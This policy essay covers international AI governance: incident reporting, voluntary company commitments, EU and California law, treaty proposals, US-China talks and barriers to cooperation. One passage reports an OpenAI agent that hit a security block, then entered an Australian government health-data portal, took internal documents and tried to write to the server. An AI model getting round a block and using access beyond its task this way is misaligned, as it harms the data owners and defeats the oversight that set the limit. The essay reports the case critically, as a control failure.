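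Developers, cloud companies and governments could all be required to report incidents, but they would first have to agree on what counts as one. The theft of a model's weights clearly counts, but a customer's failed attempt to get instructions for a nerve agent might not. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica proposed that states agree on shared terms and compatible incident reports before their next global dialogue on AI in 2027.

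Failures to report are hard to notice because a silent company may have had nothing to report. A victim, an employee or a rival may reveal the truth. Reporting can also make an honest company look worse than a secretive one, so reports need to be confidential, and the penalty for concealment needs to be worse than the embarrassment of reporting.

Sharing warnings can help developers even before all of them take part. Suppose a gang tries the same trick on five developers, each of which has a 30 percent chance of noticing it. If all five warn one another, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83 percent. If only two share warnings, the chance for those two is 51 percent. These numbers assume that the developers notice independently and that a warning arrives in time. Reporting is therefore the most promising place to start, because a warning system is only weakened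 when one company stays out, while a ban on giving dangerous help can be undone.

### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined over the following year. Their promises included having outsiders test their models, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into a scoring guide and uses it to rate the public evidence that the 16 companies kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half.

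The companies scored worst on protecting their weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them got zero. A company that guards its weights well but tells nobody would also get zero, so the study partly measures openness. Even so, rivals have little reason to trust a promise that outsiders cannot confirm, and in the game with two developers, that trust made restraint possible.

The Seoul promises were easier to check. By the end of 2025, METR had counted published safety policies from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed. Some were late, and xAI had only a draft ready for the February deadline. A published policy may also be vague or ignored. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, weeks before publishing a detailed account of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments,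 which it could argue partly because the Seoul text set no date for such reports.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses more than whether companies keep their promises. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got D or D−. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of future, much more capable systems. The grades are a year old and depend on the experts' judgement, and the institute that commissioned them campaigns for stricter regulation. Still, the three companies with the highest grades had also published a good deal about their safety work.

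At least one company has accepted a cost to keep its own rules. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the American defence department that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and early in 2026 it refused to drop these limits, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their employers to keep the same limits. This supports the premise that stated expectations change conduct, although the rules were Anthropic's own, not ones it shared with competitors.

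One promise in OpenAI's safety framework is harder to judge. The company said it would "halt further development" if a model reached a critical level of hacking ability, until it had specified good enough safeguards. Yet it released Astra, with some restrictions, after rating it critical. OpenAI presumably thought its safeguards were sufficient, but it was judging its own compliance and had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

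### Promises that have become law

The European Union has gone furthest in turning these promises into legal duties. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

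Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice that spells out the details. OpenAI describes itself as the first American company to sign the code. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. A developer can avoid the Act only by staying out of the European market, whereas it can avoid the Paris Declaration by not signing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act resembles the Seoul commitments. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects some whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which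 is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model.

Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. California mostly lets companies write their own safety limits and penalizes them for breaking those limits, which could encourage companies to commit to less. Congress has not passed a national equivalent. OpenAI supports one that would replace state laws regulating the same frontier risks. That could strengthen or weaken the rules, depending on what Congress included.

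### The case for a binding treaty

Many campaigners think voluntary promises have not been enough. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, has the support of more than 300 prominent people, including Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. They want governments to agree on AI behaviours and uses to ban, and to enforce these bans by the end of 2026. The campaign does not insist on any particular ban, but its examples include AI control over nuclear launches, mass surveillance and the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

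Under a binding treaty, a company could not avoid the rules by moving to a more permissive country. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, while an international body would check compliance. The campaign's organisers consider red lines feasible because they cover only the minimum that states can agree on, and even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They point out that states negotiated the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties during the Cold War. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, also see the companies' own warnings as a reason for urgent international legal action.

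Sceptics can answer that the treaties the campaign cites include the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke on a vast scale. Some of the proposed red lines would also be hard to agree on, because governments that use mass surveillance seldom call it that. Treaties also take time, and in September The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted that no agreement of the kind the campaign wanted existed. Two months later Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions, so the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

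Scholefield and colleagues discuss framework conventions as a way to start sooner. States first sign a treaty with general aims and institutions, then add protocols with specific duties as the science and politics allow. The UN climate convention works this way, but states adopted it in 1992 and its first protocol with binding emission targets took effect only in 2005. A similar delay would be too long for AI, so the initial treaty would need to list a few protocols and set dates for negotiating them.

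States also disagree about who should host the rules. In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that follow its standards (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, recommends a system centred on the UN. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and European universities. The two proposals have similar aims, but China seems unlikely to accept the first, and the United States seems unlikely to give the UN the powers implied by the second.

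### The case for voluntary principles first

Supporters of voluntary principles argue that states can agree on them now and revise them next year. Some researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues expect short-term progress to consist of declarations and non-binding agreements, because competition between the United States, China and Europe makes a treaty unlikely. Such agreements can help governments prepare binding laws. Companies wrote safety policies under the Seoul commitments before California required them, so legislators could see what a workable policy looked like. The G7's code also preceded Europe's binding duties for general-purpose models.

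Voluntary commitments can also delay laws. A government may decide that it doesn't need to legislate because companies have already promised to act responsibly, and a company may sign for that reason. The record since 2023 suggests that some companies do most of what they promise, while others do little and face few consequences. OpenAI, which scored best on the White House commitments, says that voluntary commitments are no longer enough, which makes them difficult to defend as a permanent solution.

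Voluntary principles therefore make the most sense for a short period and for conduct that nobody can yet define exactly. Incident reporting can already be required by law, as Europe and California have shown. A rule on how much danger is too much may need a few more years of research on testing, though each developer already makes that decision by its own standard.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

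A third group of critics objects to strict rules of either kind. Large companies can afford safety teams, outside testers and lawyers, and may welcome requirements that their smaller competitors can't meet. If thorough testing of a model costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on it, while a company with $20 million would spend 25 percent. Altman's forum could have a similar effect between countries, since those outside it might lose access to the best models. Delangue's warning about unequal access also applies here, although his company, Hugging Face, depends on openly shared models and would be harmed by rules restricting them.

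Exempting small developers answers much of this objection. California applies its strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a very high computing threshold. A start-up that trains a frontier model has already spent heavily on chips, so testing would add little to its costs. The objection is much stronger against a threshold as low as 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which would burden universities and hobbyists. However, an exemption based on revenue could also cover a small company that publishes a dangerous model.

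Rules can also slow useful work. Delay can leave a hospital without a better diagnostic tool, or a company without a model that finds flaws in its software. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. Independent testing in those countries might help it spread. Models still perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and a health ministry has good reason to check for this before buying one.

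Regulators can reduce the delay by setting a time limit for tests and letting defenders use a model before its wider release. They can also exempt most AI from testing, since a program that reads X-rays is unlikely to help anyone attack a power grid. But a model that could help design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen, and people who need the vaccine would still have to wait while testers assessed that risk.

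## What keeps states, companies and researchers from working together

The fifth premise is that enough of the important parties take part. The United States, China, Google and Meta were missing from the Paris Declaration of November 2026. Their absence matters less for sharing warnings than for withholding dangerous model weights, which works only if every capable developer does it.

### Talks and trade controls between the United States and China

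When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, but neither government defined what counts as an incident. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) closely matches the White House's text, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

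A near miss at sea shows why the definition of an incident matters. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report about American military analysts who used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's output wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the assessment and stopped the operation. If the channel had existed, American officials would have had to decide whether a mistake they had caught in time counted as an incident and, if so, admit it to China. According to Huxiu, the main dispute is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

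It is also unclear whether the channel is running yet. In late September, Huxiu described it as still a concept. A week later Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, said he understood it was already running, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). A drone that picked a single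 target by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use them | The same | Both governments' statements |
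| AI talks, September 2026 | Next session by November | Next session in November | Both governments' statements |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed, with "incident" undefined | The same | Both governments' statements |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Humans involved in decisions, no autonomy for major actions | AI always under human control | No joint text; Voice of America found Bessent's version in no written statement |

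The American and Chinese governments kept competing while they talked. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

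On 1 October, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state outlet China Economic Net, argued that technology and trade barriers leave less room for cooperation. Two weeks later, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

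Tighter US chip controls took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them.

These measures make cooperation harder, but a government that doubts its rival's promises may prefer them to an agreement. Moonshot makes the best open-weight model. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing power. That would give defenders more time to repair their systems, much as a promise to delay open models would, but it wouldn't require anyone in China to agree. However, a Chinese developer that has lost its chips this way has less reason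 to also accept a voluntary delay.

So far the best remedy has been to keep other disputes out of the talks. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative said that chip controls were not on the agenda in September, and China came to the talks 12 days after the distillation accusations. In May, the two governments had similarly created a trade board that left chips, AI and export controls "outside the room", according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Washington and Moscow also opened their hotline in 1963 while they disagreed about nearly everything else.

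Keeping chips off the agenda makes it easier to start talks but limits what they can achieve. Diplomats who aren't allowed to discuss chips can't negotiate the data centre inspections that would let others check a promise about training. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, set another limit when he said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

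### What rivals can share safely

Help with safety can look like help with capability because the same knowledge often serves both. If American researchers give Chinese colleagues a good test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network, a Chinese developer can use it to check for that ability or to train a model to have it. Training models on people's ratings of their answers makes them better behaved, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Even security advice has this problem, because American experts who help a Chinese company protect its model weights from criminals also make them harder for American spies to steal.

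Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, consider how meetings between rival countries' experts could do harm by spreading technical knowledge. This could speed up AI progress, which would leave less time for precautions, and give more people know-how they could misuse. Employers who fear leaks may also forbid their staff to attend. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to prohibit technical specifics, invite people who will respect that rule, and keep to conceptual questions. They would also avoid discussing military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest only one side can win. Subjects they consider suitable include testing before release, tracking large clusters of chips, and monitoring incidents.

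*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether working together in an area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. It identifies verification methods and shared protocols as promising areas. For example, a device that confirms which model is running on a chip doesn't make the model more capable. Each government also has good reason to let the other's engineers take the device apart, since neither would trust one that its rival had built alone.

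This conclusion is encouraging because verification is also what agreements between states lack most. But engineers would have to look for ways to cheat the device, and anyone who found one might keep it secret.

### Why companies and agencies keep misuse to themselves

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was gathering Australian medical data hit a security block and found a way into a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It obtained internal documents and tried to write to the server. CCTV News reports that OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, nearly three months after the intrusion. OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for most of that time, but after discovering it, the company took at least ten days, and perhaps nearly six weeks, to notify the government. This was a failure of control rather than misuse,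 but a company that is slow to notice and report a break-in by its own agent may be no faster when a customer's agent is responsible.

Companies have several reasons not to report misuse. A report gives lawyers evidence of what the company knew and when. It may show criminals how the company spots suspicious accounts, and it reminds honest customers that somebody may be reading their conversations. Most of the benefit of reporting goes to other companies and to people the criminals have not yet attacked.

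Suppose publicly reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and one in five concealed incidents eventually comes out. When that happens, the company pays the same $10 million plus a penalty for hiding the incident. Concealment costs a fifth of that total on average, so public reporting is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $40 million. If the company can report confidentially for $1 million, reporting is cheaper even without a penalty, because concealment costs at least $2 million on average. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that governments may get more reports by reducing the cost of reporting than by increasing the penalty for concealment.

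Intelligence agencies withhold information for different reasons. If an agency warns a company about a hacker, the hacker may work out which computers the agency is watching. An agency may also want to keep a software flaw secret so that it can use the flaw itself. The National Security Agency said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. Reuters pointed out that the agency had not said when it disclosed them, so it might have used some of them first.

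OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish accounts of how customers misused their models and how the companies responded. Anyone can learn from these, including a Chinese developer or a small bank, but they often appear months after the event, and each company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's November 2025 account of a largely automated intrusion described each stage of the attack but left out the network addresses and similar traces that other defenders could have searched for in their own systems.

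The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, can pass on more sensitive details. In March 2025 it announced that its members, all American at the time, had agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't tell how much they share. Government institutes such as Britain's AISI and its American counterpart test models and tell developers about the flaws they find. The institutes learn less about how criminals use a product, because the developer has the logs. Ten members, including the European Union, set up an international network of these institutes in 2024, without China.

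Aviation probably has the best model for making mistakes safer to report. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. It has received more than two million reports since 1976. A 2015 law gave American companies a similar incentive by protecting them from lawsuits when they shared technical signs of cyberattacks, though Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025.

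A legal protection for AI companies could cover promptly reporting what a customer did, but not knowingly serving a criminal. Victims would also need to keep their right to sue over the harm itself. Otherwise a careless company could escape liability by reporting every incident.

### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Companies may also break competition law by cooperating on safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

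American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back a product, because customers then get less and pay more. A company that decides on its own to wait does not break this rule. But in the game with two developers, each waits only if it expects the other to, so an executive who wants restraint will naturally promise to wait if the rival does. Regulators can treat such a promise as an invitation to form a cartel. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal how it and its main rival could stop undercutting each other's prices.

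Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. American engineers once had a rule against competing on price, which they said protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1978.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI says safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right about different kinds of work. Two companies that warn each other about fraudsters do little harm to competition, but they would run a greater legal risk if they agreed on a release date. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

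Regulators have given such guidance before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2020 the Justice Department told six drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to exchange information about factories for making Covid-19 treatments. Similar guidance would probably be enough for incident reports. It would reassure companies less if they wanted to slow down together, because a regulator's letter does not stop customers from suing or bind a court in another country. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem, since a company that obeys the law is not making an agreement with its competitors.

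### Scientists who cannot meet

Governments also restrict contact between scientists. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military, and it revoked more than 1,000 visas in the policy's first months. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the policy could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year, across all the sciences. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation but limited it to basic research. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told the country's leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

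The pressure also reaches scientists who already live in the United States. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent around the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that had prosecuted researchers for hiding links with China. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and the survey covered many fields besides AI. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety research the restrictions have prevented.

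Governments have reason to worry about theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for Chinese companies. But a rule that excludes researchers because of their university also excludes people who study how to stop models from helping terrorists, and it does not stop thieves from other universities.

One practical answer is to meet somewhere else. The NeurIPS conference added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because of visa problems. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland for smaller meetings, and recommend not disclosing who said what. They also think inviting people from other countries makes a meeting feel less like a contest between two sides.

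The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. Gardels gives the results of the first three in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Beijing in 2024, the participants drew up red lines, including one against AI systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice, they recommended an international body to ensure that states register models and set tripwires, which are warning signs that call for action. Developers would have to give their governments evidence that an advanced system was unlikely to do serious harm. Engineers would have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do. The scientists also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research, eventually equal to a third of spending on AI research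 and development.

Experts from rival countries managed to agree on misuse in some detail in Venice, but governments have not adopted most of what they agreed. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose people who will engage constructively, so the agreement is weak evidence of what a general or a sales director would accept. Gardels compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits Pugwash with helping to bring about several treaties. He is not a neutral judge, as he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash had closer links to their government than the Americans did, and Guest and colleagues expect the same of Chinese participants today. These links may limit what participants can say, but could also help their ideas reach officials.

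### What countries without frontier developers want

For most governments, the obstacle to cooperation is that others write the rules. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. A government that had no part in writing a safety rule may see it mainly as a way to keep powerful technology in a few countries, especially if the rule restricts the open-weight models that its universities and companies can afford.

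The history of nuclear energy gives developing countries some grounds for suspicion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty confirms the right of states without nuclear weapons to use nuclear energy peacefully, and encourages other states to help them. Many developing countries have since complained that the states selling the technology restrict it more than the treaty requires.

A poorer country can refuse to cooperate until it gets something in return, as Indonesia did in 2007. It stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. After four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted a framework under which companies that use the samples contribute vaccines, medicines or other help. In the meantime, other countries had less information about a dangerous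 virus.

For AI, these governments mostly ask for computing power, training and a say in deciding what counts as safe. They made similar requests at the Bridgetown summit. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States.

Poorer countries can also offer early evidence of new attacks. A gang may try a new method on a bank in Accra before using it in London, and the first evidence will then be in the Ghanaian bank's logs. Developers could give banks and hospitals in these countries early access to models that find software flaws, as OpenAI does for its trusted testers, and train local staff to use them. In return, governments would report incidents and prosecute the criminals on their territory. If early access goes mainly to rich countries, defenders elsewhere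 may get these tools no sooner than attackers do.

An exchange like this could start with a few companies and willing governments, without waiting for the United States and China to agree. The fifth premise can therefore be met for sharing warnings, and for testing in countries that want it. It fails for now for any promise that would require everyone to hold back their most capable models, because the United States and China have not put in writing any of the limits they discussed for those models.
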